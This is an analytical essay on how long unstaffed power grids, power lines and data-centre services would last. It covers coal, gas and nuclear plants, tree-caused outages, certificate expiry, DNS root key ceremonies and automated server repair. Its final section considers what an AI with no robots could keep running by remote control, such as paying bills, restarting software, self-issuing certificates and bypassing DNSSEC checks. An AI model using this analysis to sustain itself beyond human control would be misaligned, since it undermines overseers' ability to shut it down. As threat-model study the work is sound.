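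A restart must also happen quickly, because the equipment it needs runs on stored power. Crump writes that most telecommunications sites have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, and that critical ones have generators that extend this beyond 24 to 48 hours. Even with crews and two live neighbouring grids, Spain needed 16 hours, twice the upper limit for those batteries. If the whole continent had lost its staff, there might have been no live neighbour. An abandoned grid that collapsed completely would therefore probably stay down, apart from small areas that could restart automatically.

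### How long each type of station would run

One of the few published estimates of how long power stations would run unattended comes from Una, a power-plant engineer on the staff of the question-and-answer column *The Straight Dope*. Soon after the 2003 North American blackout, Una answered a reader who had asked how long the electricity would last in a zombie apocalypse. The estimate is untested expert judgement, based on months spent in control rooms and conversations with other specialists.

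The table gives the estimate for each type of station, along with the fuel it keeps and its forced outage rate. This rate is roughly the share of its intended running time that a station loses to unplanned failures. The outage rates are approximate and are for North American stations with crews.

| Station | Fuel or storage on hand | Forced outage rate with crews | Una's estimate without staff | Likely first cause of shutdown |
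|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8 to 24 hours in bunkers, weeks or months in the pile | 12% | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Unanswered alarm or empty bunker |
| Gas, combined-cycle | Little or none | 5% | A day or two | Unanswered alarm or low gas pressure |
| Gas, simple-cycle | Little or none, sometimes oil | 10% | Up to the pipeline's 1 to 3 days | Low gas pressure |
| Nuclear | Up to 18 to 24 months | 2% | A few days to a week | Loss of the grid |
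| Hydro | Weeks or months behind large dams | 5% | Days or weeks | Loss of the grid or a blocked intake |
| Wind | None | A few per cent | Only small areas served | Loss of the grid |
| Solar | None | A few per cent | Only small areas served | Sunset, or loss of the grid |
| Batteries | Usually 1 to 4 hours | Few long records | Not covered | Running empty |

A forced outage rate, like availability, depends on how long repairs take as well as how often equipment fails. A rate of 12 per cent means a breakdown about every 22 days of running if repairs take three days, or every 44 days if they take six. It doesn't mean that 88 per cent of an abandoned fleet would keep running.

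**Coal.** Even a plant with a large coal pile needs people to move the coal, usually by bulldozer, onto a conveyor that fills bunkers above the burners. Una estimates that the bunkers hold enough for 8 to more than 24 hours at full output, but notes that uneven distribution could start to reduce power within 2 to 4 hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every 1 to 3 hours on average. These range from minor ones, such as a reminder to flush the ash system, to warnings of dangerously hot steam.

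If alarms come every two hours and the plant trips after 12 to 18 hours, about one in every six to nine ignored alarms is serious enough to trip it, which seems reasonable for an older plant. Newer digital controls can handle more faults, but the plant still needs people to remove ash and drive bulldozers. Very few large coal plants run without an on-site crew, so there is little practical experience to suggest that one would run much longer.

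Gas turbines are often easier to leave unattended than their fuel supply. Una worked at a simple-cycle plant (a gas turbine with no steam system) that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, except that operators lowered its output at night and raised it in the morning. Companies now start and stop many such plants remotely. Combined-cycle plants use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. They are more efficient but have more pumps, valves and water chemistry to look after, and most still have a crew.

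The specialists Una consulted thought gas pipelines in most regions would keep their pressure for only 1 to 3 days without people. This is probably the least certain number in the estimate. Pipeline companies already control many compressors remotely, and many compressors burn gas from the pipeline, so they could keep running for a while. Others run on electricity, and Crump points out that these stop in a blackout, which cuts off fuel to power stations that might have restored power. Wells and gas-processing plants also need attention. In mild weather, with factories closed, the pressure could last longer than three days, but in a severe cold spell it might fall within hours.

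**Nuclear.** The two nuclear operators Una asked expected a modern plant to run unattended for perhaps a few days to a week. Fuel would not be the limit, since a reactor typically runs for about 500 days between refuellings. US rules require licensed operators at the controls, so normal operation provides no unattended periods to check this estimate against. In many reactors, operators regularly make small adjustments to the cooling water's chemistry as the fuel burns. Automatic controls can compensate for a missed adjustment, but only up to a point.

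A grid disturbance would probably trip a nuclear station before the station reached its own limit. In Spain the first reactor disconnected when the frequency fell to 47.79 hertz, and others followed within a second. After a trip, the station still needs power to cool the fuel, which keeps giving off heat. It normally needs outside power to restart too, so it would be of little help in a black start.

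Hydroelectric stations have the best chance of running for weeks. Their turbines are fairly simple, a large reservoir holds weeks or months of water, and companies operate many of them remotely. Crews still clear debris from the intake screens, maintain the oil systems and adjust the gates when the river is high. The New York Power Authority's decision to house workers at its dams suggests that managers didn't want to rely on remote control alone, at least at large sites. Run-of-river stations have little or no reservoir, so their output depends on the river's flow.

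Wind and solar plants normally run without anyone on site, and staff at one control centre may monitor hundreds of them. A wind turbine can have several faults a year, but operators clear many of them with a remote reset. Solar panels have no moving parts unless they track the sun, and they fail less often than their inverters. Even so, Marqusee and Stringer's 18-month mean time to failure suggests that equipment failures would not stop most solar farms in the first week.

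Most wind and solar plants can only follow the voltage and frequency of a grid that is already working. When the grid fails, they disconnect and stay off until it is restored, even in bright sun or strong wind. Spain had plenty of both, but they didn't keep any large part of the country supplied after its grid collapsed. Some newer inverters can set the voltage and frequency themselves, which would let a suitably equipped area keep its power.

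**Batteries.** Large batteries respond to a frequency drop in a fraction of a second and need no operator on site. They are very useful after a sudden trip but much less useful in a shortage that lasts all night, because a four-hour battery left at full output is empty by morning. A person or program has to plan when it stops discharging and when it recharges.

### From failing stations to a dark continent

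Una expected scattered blackouts in North America within 4 to 6 hours, an unstable grid within 12 hours and blackouts almost everywhere within 24. A few areas near hydroelectric stations would keep power longer, but most of those would also lose it within a week. Una reasoned that coal plants would trip first, the rest of the grid would be unable to make up the loss, and the failure would then spread.

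The first step of this argument is weaker now because coal supplies roughly a sixth of US electricity, down from 51 per cent in Una's figures. Automatic load shedding can typically disconnect at least a quarter of demand, so some grids could in principle lose all their coal plants in a day and keep running. Una's timetable remains quite plausible in regions that still rely heavily on coal.

Gas has replaced much of the coal in US power generation and now provides about two-fifths of the country's electricity. The uncertain estimate of how long pipeline pressure would last therefore matters more than the better-supported one for coal bunkers. If the pipelines lasted three days and the combined-cycle plants needed little attention, much of the grid could keep running through the first night. Otherwise, it might last about 24 hours.

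Wind, solar and batteries have changed the last step. Wind and solar, which Una could reasonably treat as too small to matter, now supply more than a sixth of US electricity. They need no fuel deliveries, which should help the grid run for longer. But solar output disappears every evening, when other stations have to start, and the Iberian blackout showed how quickly wind and solar plants can disconnect together when the voltage is badly controlled.

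A well-automated grid could last several days in mild weather, while one under strain might fail in the first few hours. Twenty-four hours is a sensible middle estimate for a grid that depends on coal and gas, though some could last longer. A region that gets almost all its power from large dams, such as Quebec, could last for weeks if its power lines stayed up.

National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also claims that fuel-burning power stations would trip within 24 hours, but it gives no data, so it adds little support. It argues that a microgrid, a small local grid with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. Days or weeks seem realistic if the equipment can run separately from the main grid, but a microgrid would last for years only if the inverter, the batteries and their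 cooling all avoided serious faults.

Una also considered a slower crisis in which operators had time to prepare. They would divide the grid into islands, cut off low-priority areas and disable non-critical alarms that could shut a plant down. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more. Coal plants had perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel, which they could stretch to six months or longer at reduced output, and a few plants next to mines could continue for years. These times are far longer than 12 to 18 hours because some staff would remain to run the control room and drive the bulldozers.

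## Trees, weather and wear on power lines

A grid that survived its first days without staff, perhaps because large dams supplied it, would then depend on its power lines. Most are bare wires in the open air. Trees grow towards them, storms break them, and the equipment at each end slowly wears out. High-voltage transmission lines carry power across a region. Local distribution lines, which are lower and usually much closer to trees, deliver it to streets and buildings.

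### How a branch stops a power line

Air is the only insulation around most overhead wires. A branch that touches a wire, or comes close enough for high-voltage electricity to arc across the gap, can give the current a path to the ground and cause a short circuit, or fault. Protective relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers to disconnect the line, often in less than a tenth of a second.

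Many faults end almost at once, so automatic equipment waits briefly and then switches the line back on, which engineers call reclosing. If a branch that caused a fault has burned away or swung clear, power returns and nobody needs to visit. *An Analysis of Electric Distribution Tree-Caused Outages* explains that a branch growing into a local line from the side typically causes an intermittent outage, because the current burns off its tips.

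A fallen tree resting on the wires, or a broken wire on the ground, causes a new fault each time the equipment switches the line back on. After a few attempts, the equipment leaves the line off until a crew arrives. Many side streets have only a fuse, which somebody has to replace by hand once it blows.

Heavily loaded lines hang closer to the trees. Current heats the wire, which gets longer and sags further between its towers. For a span of length L that sags by D in the middle, the length of the wire is about

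L + 8D²/(3L)

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) notes that a wire at 60°C on a summer morning can reach 100°C when the air is hot and still. If a 300-metre span of typical aluminium and steel wire sags by 8 metres at 60°C, warming to 100°C would lengthen the wire by about 23 centimetres and increase the calculated sag to about 9.5 metres. The actual sag would be slightly less, because the wire also contracts a little as its tension falls.

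The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the loss of one line endangers others. If three lines share a load equally and one trips, each of the other two carries 1.5 times as much current and produces 2.25 times as much heat. For this reason, NERC's *Transmission Vegetation Management*, the North American rule on trees near major lines, gives the highest priority to trees that grow up into the wires.

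NERC argues that lightning, animals and falling trees seldom cause large-scale failures because they are no more likely to cause faults when lines are heavily loaded. That is reasonable for isolated accidents, but a severe storm can bring down many lines in one night, whatever their load.

### Northern Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began when three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio hit trees and shut down within 36 minutes of each other.

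| Line | Time it shut down | Load, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

All three lines were within their limits, and a line within its limits should clear everything beneath it, so the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed overgrown trees rather than excessive sag. The Star–South Canton line had first touched a tree at 14:27. It reclosed successfully after that contact and twice more, as each contact burned back the branches, before it stayed off.

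The local utility, FirstEnergy, cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, and flew over each line twice a year. When the Hanna–Juniper line failed, a crew cutting trees a few spans away saw it touch a tree. Investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree recently cut from the middle of the Star–South Canton corridor. On a five-year cycle, crews should have had at least two chances to remove it earlier.

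None of the lines had suffered a lasting outage known to involve a tree since the start of 2001, so there had been little warning. An abandoned network might likewise run well for several summers while trees grew toward its lines at many points, then lose several lines on one hot afternoon.

FirstEnergy's operators didn't realise what was happening because their alarm software had stalled shortly after 14:14 and nothing warned them that it had stopped. The main server failed at 14:41 and a backup took over, but the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians had restarted the main server by 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't check them with the control room. Accurate measurements kept arriving, and neighbouring companies phoned about line failures, but the operators didn't believe them until about 15:42.

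Meanwhile, the power that the three lines had carried moved to lower-voltage lines, which sagged into objects below them. Sixteen of these lower-voltage lines eventually failed. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped without touching anything. Its relay detected high current and low voltage and treated the overload as a distant fault. Similar trips then spread the failure through Ohio and Michigan and into New York and Ontario.

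By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. Most of New England kept its power because it separated from the failing area and could balance its own supply and demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The investigators concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't do it by hand. An abandoned grid with the same equipment would have nobody to order the disconnection.

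### Keeping trees away from lines

After the blackout, North American regulators made tree clearance on major lines compulsory. NERC's rule covers lines of 200 kilovolts or more and lower-voltage lines whose loss could destabilise the grid. Owners must inspect each line at least once a calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections, and carry out a yearly plan of clearing work.

Near sea level, trees must stay at least 1.3 metres from a 345-kilovolt line, 2.1 metres from a 500-kilovolt line and 3.6 metres from a 765-kilovolt line. These distances are just enough to prevent an arc, so crews cut much further back to allow for tree growth and wire movement. If someone finds a tree that could cause a fault at any moment, the line's owner must tell the control centre, which can reduce the load on the line or switch it off until a crew arrives.

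The rules seem to have helped. T&D World's *Flashover Tests Verify Minimum Clearances* (2016) reports that after 2005 the industry reduced outages from trees growing into major lines. This improvement depends on repeated work because the trees keep growing.

NERC's rule isn't meant to prevent ordinary local outages. Local utilities usually trim trees on a cycle of several years. Eversource, which serves parts of New England, trims every four or five years, and National Grid in Massachusetts every five to seven. Some utilities have no fixed cycle. In a survey by the consultancy Quanta Technology, four said they instead chose unreliable lines that would benefit from trimming.

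Trimming cycles are this long because trees take years to grow back into the cleared space. Eversource's routine trimming in Connecticut clears branches within 3 metres below the wires, 2.5 metres to the side and 4.5 metres above. A tree that grows 60 centimetres a year would fill the gap below in five years, while a fast-growing species that grows 1.5 metres a year would fill it in two. Trees outside the cleared space can also fall on the line, even soon after trimming.

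Keeping trees away from power lines takes a lot of work. National Grid has more than 14,000 miles (about 22,500 kilometres) of local lines in Massachusetts and estimates that more than 2.5 million trees stand close enough to affect them. That is about 110 trees per kilometre. If one in a thousand of these trees fell on a line each year, there would be about 11 such accidents a year per 100 kilometres of line.

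Utilities in the United States spend roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year on managing vegetation near power lines, according to industry estimates. Trees commonly cause about a fifth to a quarter of outages on local lines in wooded areas, and often a larger share during storms. Both figures are approximate because utilities classify costs and causes differently. The outage share understates how much trees would matter without trimming, because it counts only the outages that occur despite this work.

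### When trimming is late

Connexus Energy, a Minnesota cooperative with 200 local circuits, sorted its tree-related outages from 2011 to 2015 by how long it had been since a crew last trimmed the trees along the circuit. T&D World's *Effect of Cycle Length on Tree-Related Outages* reports that outages per circuit rose by almost 0.2 with each extra year. Circuits in the twelfth year after trimming had nearly five times as many outages as circuits in the first. These figures imply about half an outage per circuit in the first year and 2.6 in the twelfth.

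The main comparison leaves out the 12 days with the worst tree damage. Including them increases the yearly rise from 0.19 to 0.31 outages per circuit, although the relationship becomes less regular. Extreme weather therefore seems to do more damage where trees have had longer to grow. Repair time per outage was about the same however late the trimming was, so delays mainly made outages more frequent.

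The trend may be somewhat too steep. When an outage and trimming happened in the same year, Connexus assumed the outage came first and counted it against the previous cycle, so some outages on freshly trimmed circuits may appear in the figures for overdue ones. The trend could also be too shallow if Connexus waited longest to trim the circuits with the fewest trees. Neither error seems likely to explain a fivefold difference on its own.

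*Assessing the Effects of a Vegetation Management Standard on Distribution Grid Outage Rates* (Cerrai, Watson and Anagnostou, 2019) studied 144 storms in Connecticut between 2005 and 2017 to measure the effect of enhanced trimming, in which crews remove all trees and brush within 2.5 metres to the side of a line instead of only cutting back branches. Simply comparing the years before and after trimming would have been misleading because some years have worse storms.

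They therefore trained a statistical model to predict outages from the weather, soil, leaf cover and local network, but left out data on where crews had done enhanced trimming. After the trimming, the model predicted more outages in those places than occurred, which suggests that enhanced trimming reduced storm outages by between 16 and 48 per cent. In other words, less thoroughly cleared lines had about 1.2 to 1.9 times as many.

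This compares extra trimming with ordinary trimming, not with no trimming. Cerrai and colleagues also mention an earlier study of an eight-year trimming cycle, in which failure rates tended to rise between three and seven years after trimming but varied too much for a precise estimate. There is little evidence on lines where trees have gone untrimmed for decades, because utilities rarely allow this where people still need the power.

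Recent evidence from Tennessee is consistent with these results but less conclusive. Nashville's electric utility, NES, recognised that its vegetation management had contributed to outages in winter storm Fern in early 2026, and it widened its clearances afterwards. NES also points to Memphis, where the average time customers spend without power each year has halved since a reliability plan increased trimming. Memphis aims to trim along 1,400 miles of line a year, which would cover its network of just over 4,300 miles about every three years. The plan included other measures too, so trimming may not account for all of the improvement.

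### Faults that nobody repairs

Cerrai and colleagues define an outage as a place where a two-person crew has to restore power, which excludes brief faults that reclosing clears. This makes their data particularly useful for estimating what would happen without repair crews.

They divided Connecticut into squares 2 kilometres across, with an average of 9.4 kilometres of overhead line in each. In a typical storm, 91 per cent of squares had no outage, 7 per cent had one and just under 2 per cent had more. That is about 0.11 outages per square. With 144 storms in 13 years, the rate is approximately

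(0.11 / 9.4) × (144 / 13) ≈ 0.13 outages per kilometre per year

A 10-kilometre local line would therefore need a crew about 1.3 times a year. If the crew restores power within a day each time, the line works for 99.6 per cent of the year. If nobody comes, it fails after about nine months on average.

High-voltage lines are more reliable per kilometre because they are taller and have wider cleared corridors. The table uses a rate of 0.5 lasting outages per 100 kilometres a year for these lines, a round figure in the usual range for North America. It shows the chance that a route is still working if nobody repairs anything and outage rates stay constant.

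| Route | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km of local line | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| 10 km of local line | 27% | 2% | less than 1% |
| One 50 km high-voltage line | 78% | 47% | 29% |
| At least one of two such high-voltage lines | 95% | 72% | 49% |

A fault on a local line doesn't always cut off everybody on it. Fuses can disconnect a damaged side street from the rest of the line, and some lines have switches that let power come from the other end. But many local lines have only one route to each customer, so a single broken wire cuts off everything beyond it. As unrepaired breaks accumulated, the local network would shrink from its outer ends towards the substations.

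The Connecticut rate is probably too low for this purpose. It leaves out hurricanes Irene and Sandy, snow and ice storms, and outages in calm weather. It also comes from lines where crews kept trimming the trees. The high-voltage estimate may be too pessimistic, because operators can end some lasting outages by switching the line back on remotely.

The table also does not account for tree growth. If Connexus's trend applied to abandoned circuits, a freshly trimmed circuit would have about 4.6 tree-related outages in five years and 19 in twelve, compared with 2.6 and 6.3 if the first-year rate stayed constant. Some of the later outages would occur on lines that had already failed, so they would make no practical difference.

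The estimate for two high-voltage lines assumes that they fail independently, but they may cross the same forest or share towers, so one storm or fire can disable both. Even on separate routes, the failure of one line makes the other more likely to fail because it has to carry the extra load, as the events in Ohio showed.

### Poles, transformers and substation batteries

Substations contain the transformers, breakers and relays that connect lines of different voltages. They are easier to protect from trees than the lines are, and most of their equipment lasts for decades. The table gives rough industry figures for maintained equipment. Failure rates vary widely with age, design and climate, and with the definition of failure used in each survey.

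| Equipment | Approximate failures per year | Typical life | Effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 0.5–1% | 40–60 years | Seals leak, cooling fans stop, moisture weakens the insulation |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 0.3–0.7% | 30–50 years | Gas leaks out, mechanisms stick |
| Insulators | 0.01% or less each | 40 years or more | Salt and dirt let current cross the surface |
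| Wooden poles | Under 1% | 40–60 years | Rot weakens the base |
| Substation batteries | Around 1%, rising with age | 5–20 years | Relays and breakers lose power |

Suppose a route passes through one transformer and four breakers. At the lowest rates in the table, their combined failure rate would be 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.7 per cent a year, which gives a mean time to failure of about 59 years. A 50-kilometre line would fail after about four years on average, so the line would usually fail first.

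Neglect would narrow this gap by an unknown amount. If it multiplied failure rates by 18, as poor maintenance seemed to do for back-up generators, the route's equipment would last about three years on average instead of 59. The real average is probably much longer than three years, because transformers and breakers have far fewer moving parts than diesel engines, but it would be less than 59 at a site that nobody visits.

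Wear can also remain hidden until the equipment has to operate. A breaker may stay closed for years and then stick when a fault occurs. Breakers further back then have to disconnect the fault, which cuts off healthy equipment too. In Ohio in 2003, a breaker failure at the West Akron substation disconnected five more lines. At another substation, a breaker operated so many times that it ran low on the compressed air it needed to trip, and the transformers there disconnected and stayed off.

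Substation batteries power the relays and breakers when the normal supply is lost, usually for about 8 to 12 hours. If a battery has failed unnoticed, the breakers may not open during a fault, and the current can destroy equipment. Even healthy batteries go flat in a long blackout. After that, nobody can switch the substation remotely, which makes a black start harder.

Individual poles and insulators fail slowly, but each line has many of them. A 10-kilometre local line might have 200 poles. If 0.5 per cent of the poles became too weak to survive a strong wind each year and nobody replaced them, there would be about five weak poles after five years. They might all stay upright until one strong wind brought them down together. Utilities normally inspect poles every ten years or so to find the weak ones before they fall.

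### The lines a large data centre needs

A data centre that uses 100 megawatts or more usually connects directly to the high-voltage network through its own substation, often by two lines, so it avoids most of the small wires and roadside trees that cause household outages. On the assumptions above, two 50-kilometre lines would have a 72 per cent chance of keeping it connected for three years, if power stations still supplied the grid.

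A dense high-voltage network improves those odds because power can often flow around a failed line. The rerouting is largely automatic, but each failure uses up spare capacity that nobody would restore on an abandoned grid.

Smaller data centres may connect to local lines and would be much more exposed. Large data centres may also depend on local lines indirectly, because these often supply telephone equipment, water pumps and the electric compressors on gas pipelines. A large site could keep its high-voltage connection and still lose its network link, the water for its cooling towers or the gas for its local power station.

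Damage to local lines would also reduce demand. This would help if power stations were failing, but it could raise the voltage on the high-voltage lines, as load shedding probably did in the Iberian blackout.

### Grids with too little maintenance

Puerto Rico's grid declined as its public electricity company, PREPA, fell deeper into debt, postponed maintenance for years and lost many experienced workers. In September 2016 a fire in the switchyard of the Aguirre power station blacked out the whole island. PREPA entered bankruptcy in July 2017 with about $9 billion of debt. Two months later Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the network, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power.

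Hurricane Maria would have badly damaged even a well-maintained grid, so the long blackout that followed is a poor measure of the effects of neglect. Weak poles and overgrown lines probably made the damage worse, and a lack of money and materials slowed the repairs. Puerto Rico's 2016 blackout is better evidence of the effects of neglect because it happened in ordinary weather.

Outside hurricanes, power outages in Puerto Rico averaged about 27 hours per customer a year between 2021 and 2024, compared with about two on the US mainland, according to US government figures. Some of those hours came from a shortage of working power stations rather than from faults on lines. Overgrown vegetation also remained a problem. After another island-wide blackout in April 2025, LUMA, the private company that had taken over the lines in 2021, said in a preliminary account that vegetation on a high-voltage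 line and a failure of the protection equipment were involved.

Puerto Rico's grid is one of the least reliable in the United States. Even with 27 hours of outages, its customers had power for 99.7 per cent of the year, largely because crews kept repairing what broke. Those outages show the effects of poor maintenance, and an abandoned grid would do far worse.

Cuba's nationwide blackouts since October 2024 are harder to interpret because the country's old power stations have lacked spare parts, money and imported fuel at the same time, and hurricanes have also damaged the network. Better maintenance might have prevented some breakdowns, but not the fuel shortages.

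South Africa is a clearer case because it has plenty of coal. Its state electricity company, Eskom, postponed maintenance for years to keep as many power stations running as possible, including during the 2010 football World Cup. The share of its generating capacity that was available fell from about 85 per cent in 2010 to about 55 per cent in 2023. On more than 300 days of 2023, operators cut off groups of customers in turn to keep the grid from collapsing.

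Neglect, faults in Eskom's two newest large coal stations, unpaid bills, corruption and sabotage all contributed to the decline. The figures are for power stations, so they don't show how quickly South Africa's lines deteriorated. They suggest that a fleet of power stations can take years to decline when maintenance is late but emergency repairs continue.

The planned cuts stopped for about ten months from late March 2024, after Eskom increased its maintenance. Repaired units and new solar panels both helped. To make the repairs, Eskom had to take working stations out of service for long periods and send in crews with parts.

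## What software control can fix without hands, and what it cannot

Eskom needed crews and parts to repair its power stations, but many failures can be fixed without either. A remote operator, whether a person or an AI without robots, can send a command to restart a frozen program or disconnect customers from an overloaded grid. Good remote control can keep an abandoned site running several times longer, mainly by making its fuel, spare machines and working parts last, but it cannot replace any of them.

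### Full disks, leaks and lapsed accounts

Servers record what they do in files called logs. If a server has 500 gigabytes free and its logs grow by 2 gigabytes a day, the disk fills in 250 days. Programs that need to save data then stop or malfunction. Most operators set up software to delete old logs automatically, but it deletes only the files someone configured it to delete.

A memory leak is a bug that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs. A program that leaks 50 megabytes an hour would use up 64 gigabytes in about 53 days. Restarting the program frees the memory, so a monthly restart would keep this leak harmless for as long as the hardware lasted. A remote operator could restart the program in minutes.

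Some bugs do permanent damage if nobody fixes them in time. In 2019 HPE warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of use, or about three years and nine months, unless their owners updated the firmware. Drives installed on the same day would reach the limit together. A command could install the update, but only before the drives failed, because software could not recover them afterwards.

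Services can also stop because accounts lapse. Owners usually register domain names for one to ten years at a time, and they pay for software licences, cloud services and leased network links monthly or yearly. An AI with access to money could keep paying as long as the banks' and suppliers' computers worked. If payments stopped, automated billing systems might suspend the services even if the suppliers had no staff left.

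### Certificates

A certificate is a file that helps a program check that it has reached the right server. A trusted issuer signs it and sets its expiry date. After that date, browsers and most other programs will not connect, even though the server still works.

These lifetimes are getting much shorter. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum for public certificates from 398 days to 47 in stages (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). The maximum has been 200 days since 15 March 2026. It falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029, according to UW–Madison's help page *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025). DigiCert, a commercial issuer, stays a day below each limit, so its longest certificates now last 199 days.

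Many certificates expire sooner than the rules require. Those from the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt last 90 days by default, or six days as an option, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt has announced that it will cut the default to 64 days in 2027 and 45 in 2028.

Software usually renews certificates automatically, but the issuer's computers have to be running. The table shows how much time existing certificates would have left if every issuer stopped at once, assuming software renews each certificate when a third of its life remains.

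| Type of certificate | Lifetime | Time left after issuers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, short-lived option | 6 days | 2 to 6 days |
| Let's Encrypt, current default | 90 days | 30 to 90 days |
| Longest allowed now | 200 days | 67 to 200 days |
| Longest allowed from March 2029 | 47 days | 16 to 47 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key, which is one reason Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives for the change. But an abandoned network would also lose its secure connections sooner. The same ballot cuts how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain name, from 398 days to 10. Issuers will have to repeat these checks often, and each check depends on the domain name system.

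An operator that controls both ends of a connection can get around an expired certificate by issuing its own and setting its machines to trust them. It can give these certificates any lifetime. This doesn't work with a supplier's server that requires a valid public certificate.

### The keys to the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .org. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the naming system, explains in *Inside the Room* that a key signing key signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone.

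People have to meet in person to use the root zone's key signing key. IANA manages the root zone, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside experts, called crypto officers, to be present while the signing device is active. They insert their credentials one at a time. According to CircleID (2023), the devices sit in locked safes inside locked rooms.

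These ceremonies take place about four times a year. For the one on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, the organisers allowed four and a half hours, with the next day in reserve. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), its purpose was to sign the second key for the first quarter of 2027. A ceremony in California in February did the same for the second quarter of 2026, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

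If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures on the root zone's keys would expire. Each quarter has nine slots of about ten days, and each slot has its own signature, valid for at most 21 days. The last slot of the first quarter of 2027 begins on about 22 March, so the signatures from the November ceremony would run out by about 12 April. If people left the day before that ceremony, the earlier signatures would run out by about 10 January. The signatures would therefore last between about two and five months, depending on when people left. These dates follow from the published rules and could be several days too late.

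The chain could also break sooner, because the rest of the root zone needs new signatures every two weeks or so. Verisign, the company that maintains the zone, makes these automatically with the second key, but the process depends on Verisign's power and servers.

A query for a record fails the security check once the record's signature expires, according to a manual distributed with the NetBSD operating system. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for other computers, could no longer verify any part of the root zone. Except for those that don't check signatures, they would stop finding names as their stored answers expired.

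With enough warning, people could extend this period. IANA allows its staff to sign further ahead if a disaster may prevent later ceremonies, an exception that dates from April 2020, early in the pandemic. Executives at both IANA and Verisign have to approve. IANA then holds the extra signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring, and someone would still have to release them.

An AI without robots couldn't hold a key-signing ceremony, but it could turn off signature checking on its own resolvers or keep its own list of addresses. The end of the ceremonies would therefore harm the public internet more than a data centre whose operator had prepared for it.

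The key signing key also changes occasionally, and the latest change is set for 11 October 2026. Verisign warned that resolvers that check signatures but don't have the new key will fail to find names. A spare server that has been off since before the new key came out could have this problem when it starts. Software can install the key if it can reach the server without looking up its name.

### Moving work away from broken parts

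When hardware fails, software can at least limit how much computing stops. Turyshev sets out a series of responses for the orbital data centre. The affected device first tries to correct the error or restart. If that fails, software moves the work elsewhere and switches off the faulty cartridge, then isolates the whole node and starts the reserve node if necessary. As a last resort, the cluster drops its less important work.

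Turyshev measures the result by the share of computing capacity lost over a year, which is approximately

lost share = Σ (failures per year × power affected × years out of service) / total power

The sum covers every type of failure. Software can confine a fault to one cartridge, which reduces the power affected. It can also save time by finding the fault quickly, but it can't shorten the wait for a new part.

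The cluster has 200 computing cartridges, each using 5 of its 1,000 kilowatts, and 24 of them fail each year. If robots replace each failed cartridge within a day, the cluster loses about 0.03 per cent of its capacity over the year. If nobody replaces them, a failed cartridge is out of service for half of the first year on average, and the cluster loses about 6 per cent of its capacity that year and more each year after.

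Sites on Earth also try automated repair first. *AIReSim* simulates a procedure in which software tests a faulty server and tries to fix it, and a technician takes over only if that fails. Automated repair is usually quicker than a technician's but fails more often, and either kind can return a server to work still faulty. A job can start with spare servers that take over immediately when others fail, but after abandonment the only new spares would be servers that software had fixed.

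Software can also keep a server in use after one of its parts has failed. Cloud companies usually take the whole machine out of service until a technician has replaced the part. This wastes a lot of working hardware, because a typical cloud server has 24 to 32 memory modules, six solid-state drives and six fans. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that disables the faulty module, drive or fan and returns the server to service with slightly less capacity.

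Hyrax disables a part only when its tests can identify exactly which one has failed, and it never disables more than two parts of the same type. The tests were 95 per cent accurate. In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, Hyrax reduced server repairs by 50 to 60 per cent without reducing the capacity available to customers. Microsoft had used Hyrax for only a few months, on some of its clusters.

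If an ordinary cloud fleet lost 10 per cent of its remaining servers each year and nobody repaired them, 53 per cent would be left after six years. If software could prevent 50 to 60 per cent of these losses, 74 to 78 per cent would be left. An abandoned site might do a little better, because the limit of two parts is meant to stop processors sitting idle for lack of memory or storage, and an operator with no customers could accept idle processors.

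The benefit would be smaller for AI servers, because Hyrax handles memory, drives and fans, whereas the board that holds the GPUs caused the most crashes on IBM's cluster. Lyu and colleagues also say that some repairs remain necessary, because a server stays offline if its motherboard or only network card fails. Server repairs take up about half of technicians' hours in Microsoft's data centres, and the rest includes power, network and cooling maintenance, which Hyrax doesn't reduce. If every repair took the same time, Hyrax would therefore save only 25 to 30 per cent of technicians' total hours.

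*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise predicts that over two years or more, a sealed capsule would probably fall further and further behind a data centre on land because its failures go unrepaired.

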